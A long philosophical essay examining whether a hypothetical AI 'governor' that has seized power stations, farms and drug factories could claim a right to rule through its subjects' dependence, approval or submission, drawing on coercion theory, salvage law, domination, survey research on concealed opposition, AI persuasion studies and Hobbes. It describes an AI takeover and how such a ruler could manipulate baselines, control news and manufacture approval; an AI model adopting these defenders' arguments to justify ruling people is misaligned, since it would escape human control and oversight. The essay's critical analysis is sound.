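The governor's defenders should also be careful about borrowing the rule that monopoly power isn't illegitimate by itself. Lord Hodge thought that controlling monopolies was a job for Parliament, and that judges would make business dealings too uncertain if they set aside every contract between unequal parties. A travel agency that loses in court can still ask Parliament to regulate the airline. The governor's subjects have no legislature that could regulate the governor, so the court's reason for tolerating the airline's hard bargain doesn't apply to them.

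## Dependence on a governor that threatens no one

Suppose the governor has never punished anyone for rejecting its authority, or suggested that it would. It runs the power stations, the farms and the drug factories, and people accept its rule because everything they need comes from it. It is hard to show duress here, since nobody pressed anyone to agree. But someone who needs insulin every day may feel no freer to refuse than someone held at gunpoint.

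### Threats and offers

Most recent philosophy of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* sets out several of his conditions. To coerce someone into not doing something, you must threaten her with a consequence if she does it, the threat must make doing it a much worse choice, and you must make the threat for that purpose. Dependence alone doesn't meet these conditions. A village's only baker doesn't coerce her neighbours just because they would go hungry without her.

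Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing what will happen to a person with what would have happened in the normal course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it will leave her worse off than she would normally have been, and an offer if refusing will leave her where she would have been anyway and accepting will make her better off. A mugger threatens his victim because she would normally have walked home with both her money and her life. A baker who asks £3 for a loaf makes an offer because a customer who refuses is no worse off than before.

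Philosophers call the point of comparison the baseline, and Nozick saw that people could disagree about which baseline to use. In one of his examples, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects, but a threat if the baseline is how the owner ought to treat him, because nobody has the right to beat or own him.

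In another example, a drug supplier who usually sells an addict his dose for $20 now demands that he also perform a disagreeable task. The demand leaves the addict worse off than he expected, which makes it a threat. But if he has no right to buy drugs from the supplier, he has lost nothing he was owed. Nozick thinks both the slave and the addict face threats, and he gets this result by using whichever baseline the person himself would prefer. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* objects that Nozick switches between two standards, and that anyone who rejects slavery outright can't accept a baseline that includes it.

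In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer used the moral standard throughout. On his view, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave a person worse off than she has a right to be. Suppose a pharmacist in a public health service is supposed to dispense a medicine for free but demands $50 for it. Even if he has done this for so long that his patients expect it, he is making a threat, because they have a right to the medicine without paying him. A private pharmacist who charges a fair price of $50 for the same pills is making an offer, even to a patient who needs them just as badly.

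### "Obey and receive power and medicine"

Suppose the governor now announces that people who obey it will receive electricity and medicine. One person who hears this is a diabetic teacher who bought her electricity and insulin from ordinary companies before the takeover. Another is a farmer whose village had neither a power line nor a clinic.

If the baseline is life before the governor, the teacher has received a threat, because she used to have electricity and insulin without obeying it and will have neither if she refuses now. The farmer has received an offer, because refusing would leave him as he was. Children born after the takeover had no life before it, so we would have to guess what the world would have been like if the governor had never arrived.

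If we compare the governor's condition with what people now expect, whether it is a threat or an offer depends on how the governor has behaved. If it has supplied everyone for ten years, whether or not they obeyed, its new condition threatens both the teacher and the farmer. If it has only ever supplied people who obey, neither of them expects anything for free, and both have received an offer. This comparison has the strange result that a governor could avoid threatening anyone by being harsh from the start.

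What the governor owes each of them is a moral question. The teacher has a strong claim, because the governor took the power stations and drug factories from other people and has no right to attach conditions to their output. The farmer's claim is less clear, since people disagree about whether anyone owed him electricity before. But the governor's control of production has taken away his chance to try to buy a generator or build a clinic with his neighbours. He might also have a claim that doesn't depend on what he had before. *Coercive Wage Offers* mentions that some defenders of a moral baseline would count overall welfare as well as prior rights. By that standard, a governor that could make his medicine at almost no cost might owe it to him.

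| Baseline | The teacher | The farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Life before the governor | Threat | Offer |
| What they now expect, if it has always supplied everyone | Threat | Threat |
| What they now expect, if it has only supplied the obedient | Offer | Offer |
| What they are owed | Threat | Threat if he has a right to supplies, or to the chance of getting them elsewhere; otherwise an offer |

The governor can more plausibly claim to threaten no one if it offers a new benefit. Suppose it discovers a cure for dementia that no human laboratory would have found, and offers it only to people who obey. Nobody had or expected the cure before, and the governor didn't steal it. This looks like a real offer, unless people have a right to the cure simply because they need it and the governor can easily supply it.

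Accepting a real offer can create a duty, but perhaps a smaller one than the governor's defenders want. A man who promises to keep the governor's laws in exchange for the cure may owe it what he promised, as a customer owes the baker £3. His sister, who doesn't want the cure, has promised nothing. Even the man hasn't agreed, by accepting the exchange, that the governor was entitled to rule him beforehand.

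### Why the governor also sets the baseline

The governor decides what alternatives people have if they refuse its proposal, so it can turn a threat into an offer without changing the proposal. For example, it could shut off everyone's electricity for a year without explanation, then offer to restore it to those who obey. By then people would expect to live without electricity, so the governor would be offering them an improvement compared with what they expect.

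The philosopher Harry Frankfurt also thought that the normal course of events was too unstable to serve as a baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares the proposal with what would happen if the person making it were absent. Without the merchant, his customers would have to find the goods elsewhere or go without, and his higher price doesn't make them worse off than that.

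However, whether the governor's proposal looks like an offer or a threat depends on how we imagine its absence. If it vanished tonight, the power stations might stop and the teacher would run out of insulin, so the proposal looks like an offer. But it looks like a threat when compared with a world where the governor had never existed, because other people would be running the power stations and selling her insulin. Using the first comparison would reward the governor for making people dependent, since the more thoroughly it has replaced everyone else, the worse its disappearance would be and the more generous its proposal seems.

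The moral baseline is harder to manipulate. A year without electricity doesn't change who was entitled to the power stations, though it could change what people believe about that, especially if the governor also runs the schools and the news. Children might grow up thinking of electricity as a gift. Nozick's rule is vulnerable to this kind of influence because it depends on which course of events people would prefer, and a superintelligence might be able to change their preferences too. Wertheimer's test avoids this problem, but to apply it we have to decide what the governor was entitled to take and keep. We can't settle that by pointing to its subjects' acceptance, because we need the answer to judge whether they accepted freely.

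Another approach is to look at what the governor did. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that most philosophers since Nozick have explained coercion by how a proposal changes the victim's situation, and contrasts this with explanations that focus on the coercer. Focusing on the coercer makes the governor's case easier to judge because, like Klosko's hospital that spread the virus, the governor created the need it now meets, regardless of whether its later proposals are threats or offers.

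A ruler that gained its position innocently would have a better defence. Suppose an AI company made the cheapest electricity and the best medicine, people chose to buy from it, and its competitors closed one after another. Nobody took anything from the teacher. If the company then offered to keep supplying her in return for obedience, she would be worse off than before, but it isn't obvious that she has a right to its products on the old terms. To object, we would have to say that the only supplier of something people can't live without owes them fair terms, however it became the only one. Maritime law has long included a rule of that kind.

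### What people owe a rescuer

Like Hume's wounded man, a woman with a burst appendix can validly consent to an operation by the only surgeon within reach. But she agrees only to have her appendix removed, and he may not do anything else to her that she doesn't need. She can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect, and he has no power over her once she recovers. If he had refused to operate unless she promised to obey him for life, few people would think the promise bound her, even though he didn't cause her illness and she was better off for having met him.

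Courts have ruled on rescuers who made demands like this, although for money. In 1876 the English Court of Appeal decided *The Medina*, about a ship that hit a rock in the Red Sea on its way to Jeddah with 550 pilgrims aboard. Lifeboats took the pilgrims to the rocks. Another ship, the *Timor*, answered the distress signal, but its captain refused to carry them to Jeddah for less than £4,000. The master of the *Medina* agreed, then refused to pay once everyone was safe. The court thought £4,000 excessive and awarded £1,800.

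The court didn't say that a promise made in danger is worthless, since rescuers could then never rely on one. Lennox-King's *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* quotes a judge who remarked in the same year that people accept every rescue of a ship under a kind of duress, because they give up part of their property to avoid losing all of it. In *The Rialto* (1891), another judge explained that a court will refuse to uphold such an agreement only if the parties were on unequal terms and the sum is exorbitant. *Connolly v. The Steamship Dracona*, an 1896 Quebec case in the Exchequer Court Reports about a tug and a stranded ship, states a similar rule, that the court would enforce the agreement unless the tug's master had exploited the ship's distress to make an extortionate demand.

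Most of this is now in a treaty, the IMO's *International Convention on Salvage*, which the International Maritime Organization lists as adopted in 1989 and in force since 1996. Under article 7, a court may annul or change a contract in either of two situations:

- Someone made it under undue influence or the influence of danger, and its terms are inequitable.
- The payment is far too large or far too small for the services the rescuer actually provided.

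Lennox-King points out that the rescuer need not have done anything illegitimate, or even have known about the danger. This is a large departure from the law of duress, as a contract case that Sullivan discusses shows. The salvage company Svitzer claimed it had contracted with a company called Seafuels under duress. The court rejected that claim under ordinary contract law because Seafuels had done nothing illegitimate. Svitzer had to argue separately, under maritime law, that the terms were unjust and exorbitant.

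In salvage law, the duty to pay seems to be based mainly on fairness. In a 1902 case, a French steamer, the *August Legembre*, got into trouble off the Bristol Channel. Its captain engaged two tugs and turned away a third, the *Dragon*. One of the engaged tugs refused to go ahead without a third vessel, so the *Dragon* joined in anyway. The court awarded payment to all three, reasoning that a prudent captain would have accepted the help. The captain's refusal affected the size of the award, but his debt to the *Dragon* couldn't have come from consent, since he had told it to go away.

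Consent still has a role. In the Quebec case, the agreement fixed the price, and the court wouldn't replace the agreed sum with its own estimate just because the ship had been in distress. Under the convention, an owner who reasonably and expressly forbids a rescue doesn't have to pay for it. Lennox-King would give consent a larger role. She argues that courts in salvage cases should consider how the parties came to agree, as they do in contract cases, and should require less proof that the terms were unfair. But under current law, courts can use fairness to impose a debt without consent or to reduce one that someone agreed to.

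The governor's defenders could use this to argue that people owe it something for its help, even if they never asked for help. If it had stopped a famine, the defenders might be right. But the pilgrims didn't have to obey the *Timor*'s captain after they landed in Jeddah, and the court never considered whether he had become their ruler. A debt for a rescue is usually a sum of money, and it ends when the shipowner pays it. The governor's defenders want to establish a duty to obey it for as long as it rules.

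Salvage law also relies on someone other than the rescuer to decide what is fair. Most salvage contracts use a standard document, the Lloyd's Open Form, under which arbitrators in London set the price afterwards. The captain of a sinking ship can accept help at once without bargaining, and the rescuer can't set its own reward. A governor that decided how much obedience its help was worth would be both rescuer and arbitrator.

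Someone also has to need rescuing. Lennox-King cites *The Homewood* (1928), in which would-be rescuers claimed a reward for saving a ship that was at anchor with nobody aboard, and received nothing. Similarly, the teacher in the city didn't need anyone to take over the power stations, because her lights were already on and her pharmacy had insulin.

### The kind master

Suppose the governor treats everyone fairly. It sends the teacher her insulin whether or not she obeys, and nobody expects it to stop. An argument by the political philosopher Philip Pettit would still apply. He imagines a slave whose master is so kind that he never interferes with her. Pettit thinks she is still unfree, because she can do as she likes only as long as her master lets her.

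Pettit calls her condition domination, which means being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that person uses it. To support this, he imagines a slave with a less kind master. She might learn to keep him in a good mood with flattery until he stopped interfering with her. If freedom were only the absence of interference, flattery would have made her free. Pettit thinks this can't be right, since she is still as much under her master's power as before.

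By this standard the teacher is dominated, no matter how reliably her insulin arrives, because the governor could stop sending it and nobody could make it continue. Her surgeon also had power over her while she was unconscious, but his power was checked because a hospital could dismiss him and a court could convict him.

One reply is that what matters is how likely a ruler is to interfere. People who rely on a careless human government for medicine may be more likely to lose it than people who rely on a superintelligence that has never missed a delivery. If we could be certain that the governor would always be kind, its unused power might seem to make no difference to anyone's life.

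This reply is more convincing about how much the teacher has to worry than about who is in charge. If the governor could cut off her insulin but won't, she relies on its character. If it can't, perhaps because people can run the factories without it, she relies on something that she and others control. Pettit objects to reliance on the governor's character, so a more reliable governor doesn't answer his objection.

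A better reply is that a dominated person can still make a valid choice, even if she is unfree. Suppose the kind master asks his slave whether she would rather work in the garden or the kitchen, and she picks the garden because she likes being outdoors. She has made a real choice, although he could have sent her to either. If the governor asks the teacher whether she wants her insulin delivered on Mondays or Thursdays, she can agree to Thursdays even though it could ignore her. Pettit's argument is about whether people are free, and we would need a further argument to show that dominated people can't consent to anything.

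That further argument is easier to make when the choice is about the master's power itself. If he asks his slave whether she accepts him as her owner, she may say yes and mean it. But he already claims the right to own her, and he will go on owning her if she says no. His power doesn't depend on her answer here, although it did in the case of the garden and the kitchen. The same is true of the governor if it asks people to accept its rule but intends to rule them anyway. They may be able to consent to many things it does for them, but their acceptance doesn't give it a right to rule that they could have withheld.

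### Dependence on public services that use AI

People can come to depend on AI without a takeover. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) argue that this dependence already undermines Locke's account of tacit consent. They think the right of exit that Locke relied on "collapses" when people can't take part in society without using public services that run through AI. Their examples are automated tax filing, digital identity checks and algorithms that distribute welfare payments. They argue that using such a service can't show that someone accepts the authority behind it if she has little choice but to use it.

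They discuss today's AI systems, which they treat as "structural mediators" of political power between citizens and the state, not as agents that rule anyone. They leave the idea of AI systems as parties to a social contract for future work.

Their argument also uses "exit" more broadly than Locke did. A woman who has to file her taxes through an automated system can't avoid it while she stays where she is, but she may still be able to move to another country. She has lost something closer to the ability to refuse. Today's systems don't close off exit in Locke's sense, but they can make it very hard to live under a government without accepting how it makes decisions. A welfare claimant who would go hungry without her payments has the least choice, and Chung and Schiff make a similar point about her when they criticise Hobbes for treating submission under necessity as consent.

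Chung and Schiff suggest replacing explicit consent with procedural safeguards when people can't realistically opt out. A tax authority could, for instance, give citizens time to examine and challenge a new algorithmic rule before it takes effect. They say such safeguards would "approximate the conditions under which consent could be given". The safeguards could make a system people can't avoid much fairer, as the arbitrators in London make a rescue fairer to a captain who had to accept it. But a taxpayer who must follow a rule whatever she said about it hasn't consented to it, even if she had the chance to challenge it.

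## What approval and obedience show when objecting is unsafe or useless

A taxpayer who never consented to an automated tax system may still be glad that it exists. Defenders of the AI's rule could likewise drop the claim that people have consented to it and argue only that most people are willing to live under it. An act counts as consent only if it meets conditions like Simmons's, such as people having a safe way to object. Whether the act shows that someone is willing depends on how likely she would have been to do it if she were unwilling.

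Willingness alone wouldn't give the governor a right to rule. But if most people were willing, we could expect many of them to consent given a free choice, and the governor would have less reason to deny them one.

### How much an act can show

Say that a person accepts a ruler if she is willing for it to rule her, and objects if she isn't. When we learn that she has stayed, obeyed or voted, we can use a standard rule of probability to work out how far this should change our estimate of her attitude:

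posterior odds of acceptance = prior odds × P(act | accepts) / P(act | objects)

The prior odds are our odds that she accepts the ruler before we learn of the act, and the posterior odds are what those odds should become afterwards. P(act | accepts) is the probability that someone who accepts the ruler would do the act, and P(act | objects) is the probability that someone who objects would do it. The act is strong evidence of acceptance only if people who object are much less likely to do it than people who accept the ruler.

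Suppose there is a 50% chance that a woman accepts her ruler, before we know whether she will stay in the country. (All the figures in these examples are invented.) The country is easy to leave, and everyone who accepts the ruler stays, but only 10% of objectors do. People who accept the ruler are therefore ten times as likely to stay as objectors, so if she stays, the odds that she accepts the ruler rise from even to 10 to 1, a chance of about 91%.

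Now suppose we know only that she obeys the law and that disobedience is severely punished. If 99.9% of accepters and 98% of objectors obey, the ratio is only about 1.02, and her obedience raises the chance that she accepts the ruler from 50% to about 50.5%.

| What she does | Accepters who do it | Objectors who do it | Chance that she accepts the ruler, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where leaving is easy | 100% | 10% | About 91% |
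| Obeys where penalties are severe | 99.9% | 98% | About 50.5% |
| Stays where nobody can leave | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Doesn't sign a petition that the ruler will ignore | 100% | 95% | About 51% |

The third row describes the governor's subjects, whose staying is no evidence about their attitude. The petition shows that silence can be uninformative even when people aren't afraid. If signing is safe but can't change anything, most objectors won't bother.

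Disobedience would be much better evidence. On the same figures, 2% of objectors disobey but only 0.1% of accepters do, so learning that someone disobeys lowers the chance that they accept the ruler from 50% to about 5%. But so few people disobey that we learn little about everyone else. If 98% of people obey the governor, everyone may accept it while 2% break the law for personal gain, or everyone may object while only 2% dare to disobey. Hume's usurper, whose quiet subjects hated what he had done, would have had similar rates of obedience.

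Ten years of obedience, which the governor's defenders might cite in reply, would raise the chance that people accept the governor from 50% to only about 55%, even if each year counted as separate evidence. The increase would probably be smaller, because an objector who was too frightened to disobey last year will probably be too frightened this year. A defender who was already 90% sure that people accepted the governor could remain 90% sure, but she would need a reason other than their obedience.

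### What people hide from pollsters

Approval in a poll seems more informative than obedience, since people are usually less likely to be arrested for telling a pollster they disapprove than for disobeying. How informative it is depends on how many people who disapprove say that they approve. Suppose that everyone who approves of the governor says so. If half of those who disapprove also claim to approve, a poll showing 80% approval means that 60% actually approve. If three-quarters of them claim to approve, only 20% actually do.

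We also need to know what people approve of. Someone can like the governor's results and still object to the way it took over, or to its taking over at all. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* gives social media as a real example. Platforms made it much easier for people to publish and organise, yet many users questioned why a few companies should set the rules for public speech. A poll about whether the platforms were useful would have missed this complaint.

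The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's political opinions under social or political pressure. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, and their silence makes the opposition look even weaker. A minor event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger can then persuade some of them to speak up, which encourages others, and a government that looked unshakeable may quickly lose its support. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Kuran recalls that a few weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience he would never live to see the great revolution.

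In a human dictatorship, an uprising may eventually reveal how many people were only pretending to support the regime. That is much less likely under the AI governor, because no opposition could ever grow strong enough to remove it. People who hide their views until opposition has a chance of succeeding might hide them for life.

### Asking without asking

The list experiment is the most common way to let people answer a dangerous question without revealing their own opinion. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes one conducted in Russia in January 2015. Researchers showed one randomly chosen group the names of three politicians and asked how many of them they supported, but not which ones. A second group saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin's. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average, and the second supported 1.92. Since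 chance alone decided who saw which list, Putin's name should account for the difference of 0.81, which implies that 81% of people supported him. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they did. The gap between 81% and 86% was small enough to be chance, so the researchers concluded that most of his support was sincere.

They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, when Putin was less popular and the state had become more openly repressive. This time the list estimates of his support were 9 to 23 percentage points lower than those from direct questions. It looked as though many more Russians were now lying to pollsters.

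But Frye and colleagues had also tested the method on people whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear discussing, including the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the Communist presidential candidate Pavel Grudinin. The lists produced lower estimates of support for them too.

| Survey | Person | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
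| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | About 51% |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% or 44%, depending on the list |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% |

Something about the lists was lowering the figures, unless Russians were pretending to admire Castro about as often as they pretended to admire Putin. Researchers call this artificial deflation, a tendency for people to count too few items as a list gets longer. The results for Alexei Navalny, an opposition leader whom the state had recently jailed, also suggest artificial deflation. In February 2021, 20% of Russians said directly that they supported him, and estimates from two lists were 21% and 15%. If fear caused the gap for Putin, Russians would have been afraid to be honest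 about Putin, Castro and Brezhnev but not about Navalny, which is hard to believe. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggested, though they can't be sure. They add that if the lists also undercounted Navalny's supporters, he was more popular than people were willing to say.

### The Chinese surveys

The gaps in China are larger. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) reports two online surveys from 2020, each with about 2,000 people. When asked directly, about 94% said they supported the leadership of Xi Jinping, who heads the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In the list experiments, his estimated support was between 65% and 70%. Between 85% and 89% said directly that China's system of government is the best, compared with just over 50% in the list experiments. Carter and colleagues think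 even the lower figures may be too high, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either.

Artificial deflation could account for much of the gap in China, which averaged 28.5 points across the questions about support for the regime. In Russia, using lists lowered the estimate of support for Castro by 22 points. So we can't treat the whole gap as a measure of fear, although the deflation in China may have been a different size.

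Carter and colleagues also found that, among people who told them directly that they wouldn't protest, only 8% gave fear of the consequences as the reason. In the list experiments, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. Deflation makes list estimates too low, so it can't explain why the list figure was higher. The wording might explain some of the difference, since the direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, while separate lists asked about each. Someone with both reasons could have given support when asked directly and still counted fear on the list.

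Other evidence from China is mixed. According to Carter and colleagues, one earlier list experiment found no concealment, while *Making the List* found that direct questions overstated trust in government by 5 to 14 points. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) mentions experiments in which telling Chinese citizens that a survey had links to the CCP did not make their answers more politically correct. They may not have been afraid, or they may have already assumed the party could see their answers.

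A newer study raises doubts about both how many people trust a government and why they say they do. In *The shadow of social desirability bias*, Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) compared two large face-to-face surveys in China. In one, 37.8% of people said they trusted county officials when asked directly. The other, a year later, used a list experiment and produced an estimate of 23.4%, though part of the difference could come from comparing separate surveys. The study's main subject was whether welfare programmes make people more trusting. People with health insurance or a pension expressed more trust when asked directly, but the list experiment did not show that link.

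If the people who received the most from the AI also reported the highest approval of it, direct questions alone couldn't show whether they were grateful or afraid to object. The AI's defenders might cite the pattern as evidence of gratitude, but those people might also have the most to lose by expressing disapproval.

The Russian and Chinese studies don't justify assuming that most approval under a powerful ruler is fake, so the governor's critics would be wrong to dismiss the 80% approval figure (which is invented) as nothing but fear. They can say that we don't know how much of it is sincere and would have trouble finding out. A list protects people only if nobody can work out their individual answers. A superintelligence that controls communications might infer what people think from what they read or how long they hesitate before answering. People who believe it can do this will be as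 careful with a list as with a direct question. The two methods could then give the same figure because people hid their opinions both times.

### When people mean it

Suppose, though, that the 80% are sincere. Some may have welcomed the governor from the start, such as a farmer who got electricity and a clinic for the first time. Others may have come to approve of it because they couldn't get rid of it.

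Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has it because her options are limited. The usual example is the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People do the same with jobs they didn't get and cities they can't afford to live in. They are sincere when they say they don't want these things, so a list experiment wouldn't reveal a hidden wish for them.

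Adapting can be sensible, and the happiness it brings is real. Suppose a city demolishes a woman's house to build a road, and after a few years she loves her new flat. She is better off for having stopped grieving over the house. But her happiness doesn't show that she was willing to lose the house or that she had agreed to its demolition.

We could learn more by offering to rebuild her house. If she moved back at once, she had probably only made the best of the flat. If she stayed even though she could really have the house back, we could be more confident that she preferred the flat on its merits. Even then, we would have learned only what she wants now, not whether the city had been entitled to demolish her house.

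We can't run this test on the governor's subjects, because nobody can offer them a world it doesn't rule. The governor could ask them to imagine one, but people struggle to predict how they would feel if something they had given up on became possible again. Those who were children when it took over would have little to compare its rule with.

### Approval that the ruler produced

The British philosopher Bernard Williams worried that power can shape what people think more directly. He held that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance, and he called this the critical theory principle. *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015) quotes his remark that people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise". Williams concluded that a ruler may owe its subjects a justification even if none of them asks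 for one.

Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, warns that people's acceptance of a ruler may be "an artefact of power". If a ruler could justify itself by citing beliefs it had forced on people, more thorough control would give it a better justification.

The odds formula helps to explain why such approval is poor evidence that a woman would have accepted the governor without its influence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance she would have. Suppose also that the governor can win over 90% of the people who would otherwise have objected, and that everyone else approves of it anyway. Her sincere approval then raises the chance from 50% to only about 53%.

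An obvious objection is that every state educates its citizens. Norwegian children learn about their constitution in schools that the state pays for and requires them to attend. If their later support for the constitution doesn't count because the state helped produce it, hardly anyone's support for any government counts.

Education may affect sincere support as well as what people are willing to say. In the Chinese list experiments, support for the CCP was 10 to 20 points higher among people with a college education than among those who had only finished early middle school, although not every question showed the difference in both surveys. Carter and colleagues suggest that this may be because the party has succeeded in reshaping the curriculum, or because educated people do better in the job market and have more reason to be satisfied. We can't tell from a person's education alone whether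 she learned to support the government at school or came to support it later because it served her well.

Williams needs a way to tell ordinary schooling from drilling. According to Newey, he asks whether people would still accept their rulers' legitimacy if they were not subject to force, and draws on a test from his earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*. That test is whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

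Suppose a Norwegian woman discovers that the ministry of education chose her school textbooks partly to make pupils respect parliament. She has since read foreign newspapers, argued with people who want to abolish the monarchy and watched governments lose elections, so she has reasons for her view of parliament that don't depend on the textbooks. Now suppose one of the governor's subjects discovers that the governor selected all the news she has ever read to make her approve of it. She loses most of her reasons for approving, and she has no means of finding better ones because the governor controls communications.

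Williams's principle therefore doesn't have to condemn every belief that a state has encouraged. State schools also teach us arithmetic, and we can trust what we learned because we can check it. The test is whether people could have heard the case against their ruler and changed their minds. Real states differ a great deal on this test, and a state that jails teachers for criticising it does worse than Norway, which seems reasonable.

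It is hard to imagine people free from force, however. A man whom the governor had taught since infancy might still admire it years after it lost all its power. If we remove only the force, he passes Williams's test, even though the force may have produced his admiration. We would also have to imagine him with a different upbringing, and it is hard to say what he would then have believed. The question of how he came to hold his belief is easier to apply, because he can consider it as he is now. But he would need a truthful account of his upbringing, which only the governor could give him.

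Even a clear failure of the test would mean only that people's approval couldn't justify the governor's rule. It wouldn't show that the rule was unjust or that people were wrong to like it, since the governor might have persuaded them of something true.

Williams's principle is about acceptance that coercive power has produced, so it might not apply to a governor that persuades people without coercing them. Suppose an AI left newspapers and schools alone, told no lies and argued for its own rule better than anyone could argue against it. We would still want to know how easily it could change people's minds, because that affects how much we can learn from their approval.

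### How persuasive AI is now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human.

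The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, did worse than the debaters.

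The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People were very bad at noticing when their partner had made things up.

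This last result matters here because people's approval of the governor is better evidence if they can recognise false claims about it. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it. Nobody oversees the governor in that way, so its subjects would have to rely on its honesty.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. People could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for it. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

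Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers asked people for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, the researchers offered people a new bonus, and those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than the control group.

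So the study doesn't show that AI can create lasting political allegiance. The participants were paid volunteers who discussed particular policies and could return to their usual friends and newspapers afterwards. The 12.9-point shift measures movement on a scale of agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides or became loyal to a new ruler. A claim that a superintelligence could manufacture 80% approval would go far beyond this evidence.

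The fading gives the governor's defenders little support, though, because it followed at most a few conversations on each issue. The governor would have talked to people every day for ten years and controlled most of what they heard in between. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow.

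## Theories on which people are bound without free consent

Fear and lack of choice have counted against nearly every claim of consent so far, but the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that submitting out of fear creates a real duty to obey. He was writing for people who had to decide what they owed the winners of a civil war. Later philosophers have argued that people can have a duty to obey without submitting to anyone. If either view is right, the AI governor may be entitled to obedience even though nobody freely chose its rule.

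### Promises made in fear

Hobbes thinks a promise made out of fear can be binding even before there is any government, when life is what he describes as a war of everyone against everyone. His example in chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, is a prisoner who promises his enemy a ransom. The prisoner gets his life in exchange for the money, so this is a contract and he has to pay. A weak prince who makes a bad peace with a strong one out of fear must keep it too, unless he later has some new and just cause for fear.

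In *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives two arguments that fear doesn't make a promise void. In chapter 21, he writes that a man who throws his goods overboard for fear the ship will sink does it "very willingly", since he could have refused. In chapter 20, he points out that people who choose a ruler do so because they fear one another, so if fear made promises void, nobody would owe obedience to any government.

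The argument about choosing a ruler is the better one, because most people accept that at least some promises made out of fear are binding. But people who choose a ruler for protection fear each other, while people who submit to a conqueror fear the conqueror himself. Hobbes mentions this difference and then sets it aside. Klosko's hospital example shows why it could matter, since the hospital couldn't hold a patient to a promise if it had infected him to get it.

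Hobbes also thought courts could release people from promises made out of fear. A promise to pay a thief is binding "till the civil law discharge me", so Hobbes could have accepted the ruling that released Barton from the deed he signed after death threats. But no court can overrule the governor. If it frightened everyone into signing a declaration accepting its rule, then by Hobbes's reasoning nobody else could release them from it.

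He thought that nobody could make certain promises. A promise not to defend oneself against force is always void, because people give up rights in order to stay alive. For the same reason, a subject may disobey an order to go without food, medicine or anything else he needs to live. The diabetic teacher could therefore keep taking her insulin if the governor ordered her to stop, whatever she had signed.

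### Submission to a conqueror

In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that a conqueror's right to rule comes from the defeated person's own promise to obey, not from the victory itself. A captive in chains has made no such promise, so he owes his captor nothing and may justly escape or even kill him. He becomes a subject only when he promises obedience in return for his life and the captor trusts him enough to take off the chains.

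For Hobbes, the promise can be tacit. In the closing chapter of *Leviathan*, *A Review, and Conclusion*, he considers someone whose conquerors never asked him for a promise, perhaps because he had too little power to matter. Hobbes takes him to have submitted if he lives openly under their protection, but says that if he lives there secretly, they may treat him as a spy and put him to death.

Hobbes's view is very close to what the governor's defenders set out to show. The governor asked nobody for a promise, and nearly everyone lives openly under its protection. Hobbes even advises conquerors not to demand approval of their past actions, since there is hardly a state whose beginnings "can in conscience be justified". On his view, the governor wouldn't have to justify its takeover or stay popular.

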